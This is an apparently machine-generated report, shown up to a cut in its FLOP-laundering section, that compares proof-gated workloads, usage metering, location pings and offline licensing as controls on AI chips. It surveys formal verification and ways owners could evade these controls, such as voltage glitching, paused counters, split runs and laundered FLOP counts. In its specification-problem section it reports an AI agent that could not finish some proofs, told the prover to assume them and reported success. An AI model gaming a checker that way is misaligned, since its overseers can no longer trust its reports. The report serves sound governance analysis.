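# Proof-gated workloads compared with offline licensing, usage metering and location checks on AI chips

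## Four conditions a chip can place on its use

An AI chip is a processor specialized for the arithmetic of machine learning, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) used in data centers. Most AI chips run whatever program their owner loads. Researchers and legislators have proposed chips that run only under a condition, so that a government, a treaty partner or a manufacturer keeps some control over a chip after its sale. The condition can concern the program's content, the amount of computing, the chip's location, or a permission that someone has to keep renewing. These controls are called "hardware-enabled mechanisms" or "on-chip governance", among other names. They differ greatly in what they can establish and in how close anyone is to building them.

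### What the chips do

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and training sets their values. During training, chips calculate the model's predictions for a batch of text, measure the error, adjust each weight to reduce it, and repeat with the next batch. During inference, chips use the finished model to calculate an answer to each request, and the weights stay fixed. The same chip can do either job without any change to its hardware.

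Developers usually measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. The largest known run listed by the research institute Epoch AI, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at the precision common in training, so a single H100 would need some 16,000 years for a run of that size. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Finishing in nine months would take more than 20,000 H100s, even if none of them ever sat idle.

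All those chips have to work as one machine. Each handles a share of the data or a slice of the model, and they must combine their results before taking the next step, so developers connect them with very fast links. *Part II* of a series on hardware guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two training runs whose developers published the details. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days, many of them from faulty hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days on 2,048 H800s, a chip with slower links that it used because US export controls kept it from getting H100s. Inference is easier to split up, because one copy of a model fits on a few chips or a rack of them and the copies don't need to exchange anything. A control on training has to cover thousands of chips working together, some of which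 fail and are replaced during the run.

Rules are easier to enforce on chips than on data or algorithms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy and send abroad, while chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. Very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Epoch AI. Only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only one, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A handful of governments could therefore get a control built into every new cutting-edge chip.

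A condition applies only to chips that carry it, so it has to be added to chips already in use, through an add-on part or, more quickly, new code. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. About 1.1 million of the rest are attributable to China, and the remainder belong to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners.

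### Signed firmware, keys and attestation

That code would be firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and manages its basic functions. An owner who could freely replace the firmware could remove any control written into it. The standard defense is a digital signature, which the manufacturer adds to each firmware release using a secret number called a private key. The chip stores a matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. With secure boot, the chip checks the signature every time it starts and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid.

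Signature checks alone don't keep out old firmware with bugs, because it was validly signed too. Rollback protection can block such firmware with a counter that only increases, and the chip rejects any firmware whose version number is below it. This works only if someone raises the counter. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, notes that a chip last updated before a flawed release could go on using that release indefinitely. A regulator would therefore want evidence that the counter had increased.

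In attestation, a chip responds to a request by signing a short statement of facts about itself, such as its firmware version and counter value. Each chip signs with its own private key, and the manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys. Anyone with the list can confirm which chip signed the statement and that nobody has altered it. Some processors also contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that protects code and data even from the machine's owner and can attest to the software loaded there.

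Much of this technology is in everyday use. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that iPhones use it to block unauthorized apps and that Google uses it to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. Nvidia's product brief lists secure boot and rollback protection for the H100.

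But companies built these features mainly to protect a chip's owner from outsiders. Under a usage control, the attacker may be the owner, who has physical access to the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which someone loads altered firmware, then jolts the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, so that an unprotected chip accepts it. An owner who read out a chip's private key could sign any statement in that chip's name. For every control, it matters how hard such attacks are to repeat across thousands of chips.

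### One training run, four conditions

Suppose a company plans to train a language model on 16,000 H100s for eight weeks. If the chips run at 40% of their top speed, which is typical for large runs, the training will use about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A proof-gated workload runs only if the hardware first verifies a proof about its content. If the law forbids training on data that would help someone build weapons, for example, somebody first has to turn that rule into a specification precise enough for a machine to check. The company then submits its program with a content-level proof, which is checkable evidence that the program meets the specification. If the proof is missing or invalid, the hardware doesn't run the program. In a looser arrangement, the check happens during or after the run, and a company that fails it loses a certificate of compliance but keeps its model. The most detailed proposal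 of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), in which an auditable processor attached to the AI chip does the checking and the company's code and data stay private.

Usage metering counts a chip's operations, or a stand-in such as clock cycles, regardless of what the program is for. Counters in each chip keep totals for the whole run, and the chip signs them. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and this run would use about three times that. Yet each of the 16,000 chips would perform only about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, a five-thousandth of the threshold. A reading from one chip is therefore almost useless to a regulator, and someone has to establish which chips worked together and add up their counts. If the total is too high, a reporting scheme leaves enforcement to the law, while a capping scheme stops the chips.

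In ping-based location verification, a trusted server checks where a chip is by sending it a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometers away. The server can repeat the check as often as the rules require, before and during a run. A typical use, described in CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), is to confirm that a chip is not in China.

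A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away or just that the network is congested. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could presume a chip is in a forbidden location if its replies can't rule that out. Regulators might then inspect the chip, or in stricter designs the chip might restrict its own operation.

Offline licensing requires a chip to have permission to run. In Petrie's design, the chip checks for a license when it starts up and again each time a license runs out. The license is a small file, signed by a regulator, that names one chip and grants it a number of clock cycles. It can be loaded onto a chip that has no internet connection. Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, enough to run an H100 for about a week. The eight-week run would use eight or nine licenses per chip, well over 100,000 in total. If the regulator stopped issuing licenses and the company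 had none in reserve, the run would stop within days. A later design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), would place thousands of hardware blocks on each chip, each with its own check for current authorization, so that an attacker could not unlock the chip by defeating just one.

The license check examines neither the program nor the chip's location, but the regulator can examine both before signing the next license. Petrie and Aarne describe renewals that depend on auditors first receiving evidence of how the company has used its chips. A license can therefore be used to enforce a content rule, a compute limit or a location rule, with a delay as long as the license lasts.

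### Verification, enforcement and two kinds of violator

Verification shows whether someone kept a rule, while enforcement prevents the chip from breaking it. A license enforces, but a signed meter reading or location ping only verifies unless the designer adds a cutoff. A content check enforces if the hardware refuses to run a program that fails it, and only verifies if the hardware just withholds a certificate. For instance, a trusted execution environment makes it hard to falsify the record of a training run, but it doesn't stop a developer from running different software and keeping no record.

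Which condition a government needs depends on who it expects to cheat. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale with three settings. In the minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to being discovered. In the covert setting, they will spend heavily but still want to avoid discovery. In the open setting, they spend heavily and don't care whether they are discovered.

If a company subject to domestic law cheated, it would usually do so secretly, and each additional person who knew would be a potential whistleblower. That risk offers only partial protection, since dozens of employees took part in Volkswagen's rigged emissions tests, the precedent that Petrie and Aarne cite. They expect that a state secretly violating a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists to the work.

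Tamper evidence may be enough to deter covert cheating. If opening a chip's enclosure leaves a mark and inspectors visit at random, a violator can't open many chips without being caught. But broken seals don't deter a government that has publicly left a treaty, because there is nothing left for inspectors to expose. Only a chip that disables itself when someone tampers with it can still enforce the limits that government agreed to.

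The same difference appears in the eight-week run. If the company disconnects from the internet, the location pings stop and the regulator knows that something is wrong, but the training continues. Under offline licensing, disconnecting doesn't help the company, because the allowance on each chip keeps shrinking. To keep training, it would have to defeat the license check on thousands of chips. An open violator may be able to do that. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state that assigns thousands of experts to find one flaw and then exploits it across its whole fleet.

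Petrie and Aarne would accept imperfect security if evading it weren't worthwhile for most actors. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the standard should be tamper evidence, modeled on international nuclear inspections, rather than tamper-proofing. That seems right for covert cheating but is less convincing for open defiance.

### What kinds of evidence exist

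Some claims about these controls can be settled by logic alone. For example, two programs with different purposes can use the same number of FLOP, so even a perfectly accurate count can't tell them apart. It is harder to determine whether a particular control would work in practice, and most of the literature consists of designs on paper. A good design exposes obvious flaws and gives a rough idea of the effort required (Petrie guesses six months for a robust firmware version of offline licensing), but it can't show how well the finished control would withstand attack.

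Researchers have tested some of the components, generally under favorable conditions. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but adds that nobody has systematically tested it on workloads disguised to fool it. Researchers have also simulated the cost of location checks, with results that depend on their assumptions about networks and cheaters. Policy analysis examines who would want a given control and who would tolerate it.

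The most tangible evidence comes from products already on the market. Intel sells licenses that unlock extra features on some of its processors, under the name Intel On Demand. This shows that chips can check licenses in commercial use, but it provides little evidence about whether the checks would withstand a customer with a laboratory and a strong motive to bypass them.

Few of these controls have been tried at close to the necessary scale. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. He rated location checks by timing "near-term," but placed on-chip metering, flexHEG and hardware off-switches among ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne, however, mention an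 early flexHEG prototype that measures power use.

Location checks are the closest to ready of the four, but even their feasibility is disputed. The US chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements in one bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," while a cosponsor of the bill says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

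## What a proof about a program can show that a count or a location cannot

Operation counts, locations and licenses all concern the circumstances in which a chip runs a program. Enforcing a rule about the program itself requires evidence about its content, and a mathematical proof is the strongest such evidence. The idea of attaching a proof to a program dates from the 1990s, when the aim was to run code from untrusted sources safely.

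### Proof-carrying code

An operating system's kernel is the core program that controls the rest of the machine. Some outside programs, such as packet filters, run inside the kernel for speed. A packet filter scans each message arriving from a network and selects the ones an application needs. A faulty or malicious filter could corrupt the whole machine. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a way to accept filters from untrusted sources.

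In proof-carrying code, a kernel's designer first publishes a policy in logical notation. In one experiment, the policy allowed a packet filter to read the incoming packet, write only to a 16-byte scratch area, and jump only forward in its own code, so that it always finished. The supplier writes a filter and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel then uses the filter's instructions to derive a logical formula which, if true, guarantees that the filter obeys. A small checker tests whether the attached proof proves that formula. If it does, the filter runs at full speed with no further checks.

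The kernel derives the formula itself, so a supplier can't get a program accepted by attaching a proof of something else. Altering the program later normally changes the formula, so the old proof no longer proves it. If the old proof still does, the altered program is safe too.

Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Necula and Lee's checker took up about five pages of code and needed 1 to 3 milliseconds per filter. The filters ran about ten times as fast as those in a standard system that checked each operation during the run. The longest filter had only 47 instructions, yet their theorem prover needed occasional help from a programmer. They called automating proofs one of the most serious obstacles to wider use.

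### A chip that refuses unproven programs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed applying this idea to GPUs. A global standard would require makers of powerful chips to build them to refuse any program that lacks a proof of compliance with a specification. People would write the specification with help from AI. AI would write the program and find the proof, but would not help write the proof checker, which can be only a few hundred lines long. They compare this to drug approval, except that the hardware would enforce it automatically.

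The same paper also proposes much cruder controls. A program could carry an expiration date, which the hardware would enforce with its own clock. A chip could contain a GPS unit and work only in certain places. Similar to an offline license, a chip could also need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, which a regulator could withhold to shut it down. Tegmark and Omohundro list these controls as useful applications of the same secure hardware, so they evidently see them as complements to proofs.

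### Four kinds of evidence called "proof"

People use the word "proof" for several kinds of evidence about a workload. Necula and Lee meant a deductive proof, which shows that a program meets its specification on every possible input before anyone has run it. A regulator who relies on such a proof has to trust the specification, the checker, and the proof's model of the machine. If the proof is about source code, the regulator also has to trust the compiler that turns that code into machine instructions.

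A cryptographic proof shows that someone carried out a particular calculation as stated. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, describes such proofs for language models. The method splits a model into its layers, produces a proof of a few kilobytes for each part of a layer, and links the proofs with cryptographic fingerprints. A customer can then check, without repeating the calculation, that an answer came from the stated model. The customer has to trust the cryptography and the translation of the model into a form that the proof can cover, but not the provider's hardware. Producing the proofs takes a lot of computation, since even a small model with 124 million weights would need more than a billion constraints if treated as one piece. A correctly calculated answer can still be harmful, and Wang does not cover attacks on the model itself or the verification of training.

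Attestation can establish which program a chip loaded, but the regulator still has to find out what that program does. Attestation also depends on trusting the manufacturer, the firmware and the secrecy of the chip's key. By contrast, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* stresses that a host can check a deductive proof without using cryptography or consulting anyone.

The weakest kind is a statistical classification, such as one made by the software Ansari cites, which recognizes AI training with 95% accuracy. If 10 out of 10,000 workloads are forbidden and such software misclassifies 5% of each type, it would flag nine or ten of the forbidden workloads and about 500 permitted ones.

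### The shared-signal test

A control measures some signal, such as a count, and admits or blocks a workload based on it. If a permitted workload and a forbidden one produce the same signal, the control has to treat them alike, so it makes a mistake about one of them. Measuring the signal more precisely doesn't help, and neither does deciding at random. If the control admits workloads with that signal with probability *p*, it wrongly blocks the permitted one with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly admits the forbidden one with probability *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

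Suppose the law requires developers to pause training at set points and test whether the model can help someone design a weapon. Two training runs, each the size of the eight-week example, take place one after the other on the same chips at one licensed data center. Run A uses 1% of its computation for these tests, while run B skips them and uses that 1% for extra training. Both runs have the same operation count, send location pings from the same building and use the same number of licenses, so even combining the three controls would not distinguish them.

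Only run A's developer could prove that its program never passes one of the set points without running the test, because the claim is false for run B. A regulator could also catch run B by sending an inspector, or by refusing to renew the license until the test results arrive. In both cases, though, the regulator would still be relying on evidence about what the program did, obtained from the inspector or the test results instead of a proof.

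For other rules, a count is enough. If no run may exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, an accurate count of a run's FLOP shows whether it is allowed.

The test also shows what a proof cannot establish. A proof about a program's text depends only on that text, and anyone can copy the two together. The proof remains valid if the program runs in an embargoed country, runs for the thousandth time, or is run by a thief. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that the operating system could remember which proofs it has checked, so later runs wouldn't need a check.

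Limits on individual programs also do not limit the total computation. Necula and Lee note that a policy can cover a program's use of resources, but a developer could divide a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP into 1,000 programs, each with a valid proof that it uses no more than 3 × 10²² FLOP. To enforce a rule about place, quantity or user, the hardware needs information from another source, such as a location check, a counter or a license.

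### The claim that only proof gives safety

Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call provable safety the only path to controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, not his better-known incompleteness theorems. It establishes that in first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, a statement can be derived from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation that fits them. Computers have a finite number of states, so they argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.

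The first step is correct if the axioms describe the machine completely and the property concerns only the machine's own states. The machine is then the only situation that fits the axioms, so if no proof exists, the machine really does violate the property. If the description leaves something out, the lack of a proof may be due only to that omission. Even when a proof exists, it could be far too long for anyone to find. An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory has about 2 to the power of 640 billion possible memory states, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a way to avoid checking them one by one.

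The rest of the argument is weaker. A flaw can exist without any attacker being able to find it, and a system can be safe even if nobody has proved that it is. Tegmark and Omohundro accept the second point, but reply that people would then have to rely on evidence that an adversary could manipulate. That is a good reason to want proofs where they are available, but it doesn't make other controls worthless. A count or a license might meet Petrie and Aarne's more modest standard, that evasion shouldn't be worthwhile for most actors.

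### Rice's theorem and programs designed for proof

A common objection is that nobody can verify programs in general. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, makes this precise. If a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

Suppose someone had a perfect detector for programs that ever print a certain password. For any program P, they could build a new one that runs P with its output switched off and prints the password if and only if P finishes. Running the detector on the new program would therefore show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Real chips have finite memory, so the question is computable for them in principle, but a general method would have to go through an astronomical number of states.

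A proof-gated chip avoids this problem because it doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs. It runs only those that come with a valid proof and refuses the rest, including some harmless ones. Developers can design programs to make the proof easy. Necula and Lee's filters, for example, could only jump forward, so they always finished. Where a proof is difficult, developers can add a check to the program, such as confirming that an address is in range before writing to it, though this slows the program slightly. They would have to build their training software with proof in mind.

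They would also have to find the proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) says verified software is rare because people have had to write the proofs by hand. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would remove this obstacle, and so far they have been largely right. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. Nobody has to trust the AI, because the checker rejects incorrect proofs.

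Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, an operating system kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days. The proof runs to about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel, and nobody had to read it. The project exposed 11 bugs in xv6. It still took a lot of human direction, and the instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. The theorem also doesn't cover some important properties, such as whether one program can leak data to another.

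The agents still fail on harder tasks. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to write the code for 43 software projects and prove that it met every specification. The best agent completed 27, and ten were beyond every agent tested. Progress in pure mathematics is only a rough guide because, as *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) points out, it need not carry over to verified code. But agents have plenty of material to practice on. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes an automatic pipeline that has produced 11,533 candidate specifications for 2,045 programs and can generate more with more computing power. The software that trains a large model is much bigger than xv6, but proofs seem to be getting easier to obtain.

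### The specification problem

A proof that a program meets its specification is only as useful as the specification. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software and prove 49,280 statements about it. In one component, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for deriving encryption keys. Every proof still passed because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The mistake showed up only when the component failed to exchange encrypted messages with a standard program. Another time, an agent couldn't complete some proofs, so it told the prover to assume the missing statements and reported success.

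A high rate of "verified" programs can therefore mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing AI system for writing verified code. On one standard set of programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of those had a guarantee tied to a separately defined specification, and about 95% guaranteed nothing specific about the program's result. They also tested their own system, which always ties the guarantee to such a specification, and 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

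A developer who wanted to skip a required safety test would have a strong incentive to exploit such gaps. If the specification required only that the program call a routine named "safety test", an empty routine would satisfy it. The regulator would have to write the specification, protect it from changes, and test it on programs it should reject. Another paper by Philipp, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), describes a system that freezes specifications after review. This stops an AI agent from weakening them, but the system can still freeze a specification that is wrong.

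Rules about the steps of a program are much easier to specify than rules about its effects on the world. An engineer could write down precisely "read training data only from files on this list" or "run this test after every 10²⁴ FLOP", but would find it much harder to specify "the finished model must not help anyone build a weapon". *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) notes that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so anyone who measures it must use a substitute, such as an automated judge of the model's answers. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents, lists translating requirements into formal language as one of the field's unsolved problems.

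Tegmark and Omohundro reply that proof can achieve a lot before anyone knows how to specify "don't harm humans". Their example is computer security, where it is fairly easy to specify that nobody may gain access without valid credentials. The argument is convincing for security, but they also give far more ambitious examples, such as DNA synthesis machines that won't operate without a proof of safety. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that such biological guarantees would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

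### Proofs about neural networks

Even if a regulator had a good specification of how a model should behave, someone would still have to prove that the model's billions of weights satisfy it. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy verification. They propose using neural networks to discover knowledge and methods, then having AI convert these into ordinary code that is easier to reason about. Nobody has yet converted a leading language model in this way. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that verified replacements for general-purpose AI would be uncompetitive.

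Direct proofs about neural networks are still far from reaching the scale of the largest language models. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call the verification of neural networks an open problem. The contest includes an image classifier with 138 million weights, for which a typical task is to prove that tiny changes to some pixels can't change the label. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has about 3,000 times as many weights. The contest also includes image classifiers built on the transformer, the design behind language models, but these have only two or three layers and label about 60% of test images correctly.

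More limited guarantees are possible for real language models. Wadhwa and colleagues' method explores a model's possible answers to one prompt, starting with the most likely. It adds up the probability of the answers that pass a given check and of those that fail. The unexplored probability is the margin of uncertainty, so the bounds are certain, unlike an estimate from a sample of answers. They ran the method on models with 4 billion to 70 billion weights. But the bounds apply to one prompt at a time, and extending them to a population of prompts again requires statistical estimates. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) describes a similar pattern across the field, in which guarantees at the scale of language models cover things like filters, test sets or records of actions rather than the network's worst possible behavior.

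For now, it is more realistic for a proof-gated chip to require a proof about the training program than about the model it produces. Such a proof would show that a training run includes its safety tests, but not that the model is safe.

### The hardware underneath

Every deductive proof about a program assumes a description of the machine. Necula and Lee left out details such as timing and interrupts because a complete description of their processor would have been too complex to trust. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used a far more detailed description, the official model of the RISC-V processor design, and found a bug in that model. Ladner and colleagues explain that many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but real chips round numbers, so a borderline case can come out differently on different hardware.

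The checker can also be wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that even a superintelligent AI can't prove a falsehood, but it might get a faulty checker to accept one. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp reports flaws in three existing proof checkers that undermined their guarantees. Philipp's remedy is to build two checkers for most types of proof and to verify the checkers themselves. The paper excludes attacks on the hardware.

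Those attacks are the main worry on AI chips. Under a proof-gating rule, the chip's owner may want the check to fail, whereas the machine's owner in Necula and Lee's setting wanted it to work because it protected the owner from other people's code. A chip's owner could attack the circuit that does the checking rather than the mathematics. Tegmark and Omohundro recognize this danger and want sensors that detect tampering and erase the chip's keys in response, ideally with a proof that the sensors would catch every physically possible attack. They list this as a challenge for future research, and warn that an attacker could also trigger such defenses on purpose to disable chips.

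A regulator in another country also needs to know that the chip checked the proof. The chip can report this through attestation, but then the regulator is relying on a key staying secret inside hardware that the other side controls. If a jolt to the supply voltage can make a chip skip a signature check, it may also be able to make the chip skip a proof check.

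## Usage metering: adding up computation across many chips

Adding up the computation behind one model is much harder than counting what one chip does. Usage metering looks like the simplest of the four controls because a limit on the size of training runs requires only a correct total, and AI chips already have counters that record how heavily they are used.

### What existing counters record

An H100 has 132 processing units called streaming multiprocessors. Each contains tensor cores, which are circuits built to multiply small matrices, and these do nearly all the arithmetic of training a language model. At 16-bit precision, each multiprocessor's tensor cores perform 4,096 FLOP per clock cycle, and their clock runs at up to 1.83 billion cycles a second. Multiplying the three numbers gives the chip's top speed, about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second.

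Data center operators can continuously read a chip's current clock speed and the share of cycles in which its tensor cores were busy. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine the two. If the tensor cores are busy in half of all cycles and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, the chip is working at 40% of its top speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second.

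In tests on single matrix multiplications, this estimate was usually within one to three percentage points of the true value. It tended to be slightly high because chips pad matrices with zeros to fit a fixed tile size, and the counters include that work. On 608 real training jobs, the counters and the training software differed by 6.2 points on average, a large gap given that average utilization was only 25%. Some of the gap came from errors in the software. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported 54% utilization while the counters showed 26%, because one of its formulas assumed larger layers than the model had and overstated the FLOP about threefold.

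That was an honest mistake in code written by specialists, and regulators currently depend on such figures. Ansari notes that neither the EU nor the US has set up an independent technical way to check the training totals that companies report.

The busy share does not depend on which number format a program uses, but an H100 performs twice as many FLOP per cycle at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. A utilization of 40% could therefore mean 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second at 16-bit or 8 × 10¹⁴ at 8-bit. When Pedersen and colleagues monitored a training run that mixed three formats on 6,144 newer chips, they needed to know how much of the work used each format to calculate the run's top speed.

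According to *Profiling*, part of NVIDIA's technical documentation, the readings are averages over an interval and don't identify the code that produced them. An operator can also pause the readings with a single command, which leaves them blank. Engineers need this option because other diagnostic tools use the same circuits, but it would also let an owner switch off the meter during a forbidden run.

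### Reports and caps

A regulator would need a meter that the chip's owner can't edit. O'Gara and colleagues suggest taking the readings inside a trusted execution environment and having the chip sign them. The readings could still have gaps. The regulator could give owners a reason to keep the meter running by counting any missing time as use at the chip's top speed, which is about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day for an H100 at 16-bit precision.

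Some of the tools for reporting usage already exist. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the company's monitoring software collects from enrolled machines, including each GPU's serial number and clock speed. NVIDIA designed the software to find faults and help operators plan, not to catch a dishonest operator.

A designer can turn a meter into a cap by adding logic that stops or slows the chip when the running total reaches a maximum, which a signed license could set. Ansari compares putting the meter in thousands of small blocks spread across the chip, in a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure, or in the chip's existing counters. The existing counters are the cheapest option and, in his view, the weakest, because firmware can reach them and engineers designed them for debugging. He would use them for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and keep the sealed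 processor for treaties. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

### One run or twenty-nine

Suppose the meters are perfect, and each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A company could use 29,000 chips for 100 days to train one very large model. Or 29 companies could each use 1,000 chips for 100 days to train a model of about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. In both cases, every chip's meter reads about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP at the end. A per-chip cap low enough to stop the large run would also stop the small ones.

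In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues favor caps built into hardware, but warn that developers could evade them by splitting up a training run. Petrie and Aarne describe a simpler lie, in which a company says that 80% of its data center is serving customers and 20% is training, when all of it is training one model.

One way to catch that lie is to account for all the computation a site could have performed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how operators would declare what their chips did and inspectors would verify the declarations, partly by re-running some of the work. A hidden run could have used only the capacity that remains unaccounted for. If a site could have performed 10²⁶ FLOP and inspectors confirm that 95% went to declared work, a hidden run can't have used more than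 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Metered totals can exceed what a company declares even when the company is honest, because chips often discard intermediate results during training to save memory and calculate them again later. A company might truthfully declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. An inspector who sees only the meters can't tell whether the difference is recomputation or a second model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates "model FLOP", which leave out the repeats, from "hardware FLOP", which include them, and one of its options is to cap hardware FLOP at a multiple of model FLOP. A law has to specify which count applies, because with the same proportion of recomputation, a run of 8 × 10²⁴ model FLOP, below the EU's 10²⁵ threshold, would register on the meters as 1.2 × 10²⁵.

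### Sending the count along with the data

A regulator could trace the computation behind a particular model instead of accounting for a whole site. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching to every intermediate result a receipt recording how much computation went into it. Petrie and Aarne develop this into an algorithm that relies on an interlock, a component that all data entering or leaving the chip must pass through.

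First, the operator turns each chip off long enough to clear its memory, then on again. The interlock creates a new session ID for the chip and sets its count to zero. It then keeps a log of session IDs and the FLOP count for each, starting with its own chip. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock sends the entire log ahead of the data. The receiving interlock copies any session IDs that are new to it. If it already has a count for a session ID, it keeps the higher count. Adding up the counts in the log gives the total computation that could have contributed to the data on that chip.

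Their example shows why the log needs a separate entry for each chip. Chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends the result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With the log, B sends back "A: 2,000, B: 1,000". A already has the first entry, so it adds only the second and gets the correct total of 3,000. If A had performed 500 more in the meantime, it would keep its own entry of 2,500 instead of B's older, lower figure, and the total would be 3,500.

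The method also tolerates chip failures, because the last count a failed chip sent remains in the other chips' logs and its replacement joins under a new session ID. Each chip adds 28 bytes to the log, 16 for its ID and 12 for its count. A log for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, and one for the 16,000 chips in the eight-week example less than half a megabyte. Petrie and Aarne consider 30 megabytes minor next to the gigabytes that chips typically exchange. A log that size would be a heavier burden on small, frequent messages, but they suggest that intermediate nodes could summarize the counts of whole groups.

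The total can be too high because a chip's count covers everything it has done since its last restart, including unrelated jobs. It can also be too low if a chip is still calculating while it streams out a result, because the log it sent ahead doesn't include that later work. The interlock therefore adds an allowance to the count in advance and halts the stream if the chip exceeds it. Petrie and Aarne mention that the total may also miss work toward messages a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to generate examples of reasoning. If all of a chip's attempts fail and it sends nothing, its work never reaches the log.

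### Results that return as "external data"

The log works as long as data stays among chips with interlocks. But every training run also needs data from outside, and a developer can use that input to reset the count. The developer trains a model up to the limit of, say, 10²⁶ FLOP, saves the weights on an ordinary disk, restarts the chips, and loads the weights as if they were training data. The chips now have new session IDs, and the count starts again from zero.

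When an interlock exports data, it can sign a certificate containing the log, so a developer could reload the weights with their history attached. A dishonest developer would omit the certificate, which Petrie and Aarne call FLOP "laundering". They offer two remedies for data without a history.

In the first, an auditor inspects the data, perhaps by sampling it and checking the sources, and signs a statement that people produced it. The statement contains a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The interlock logs the hash of incoming data so that someone can later match it to the auditor's statement. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter without an audit, as long as the log records the running total.

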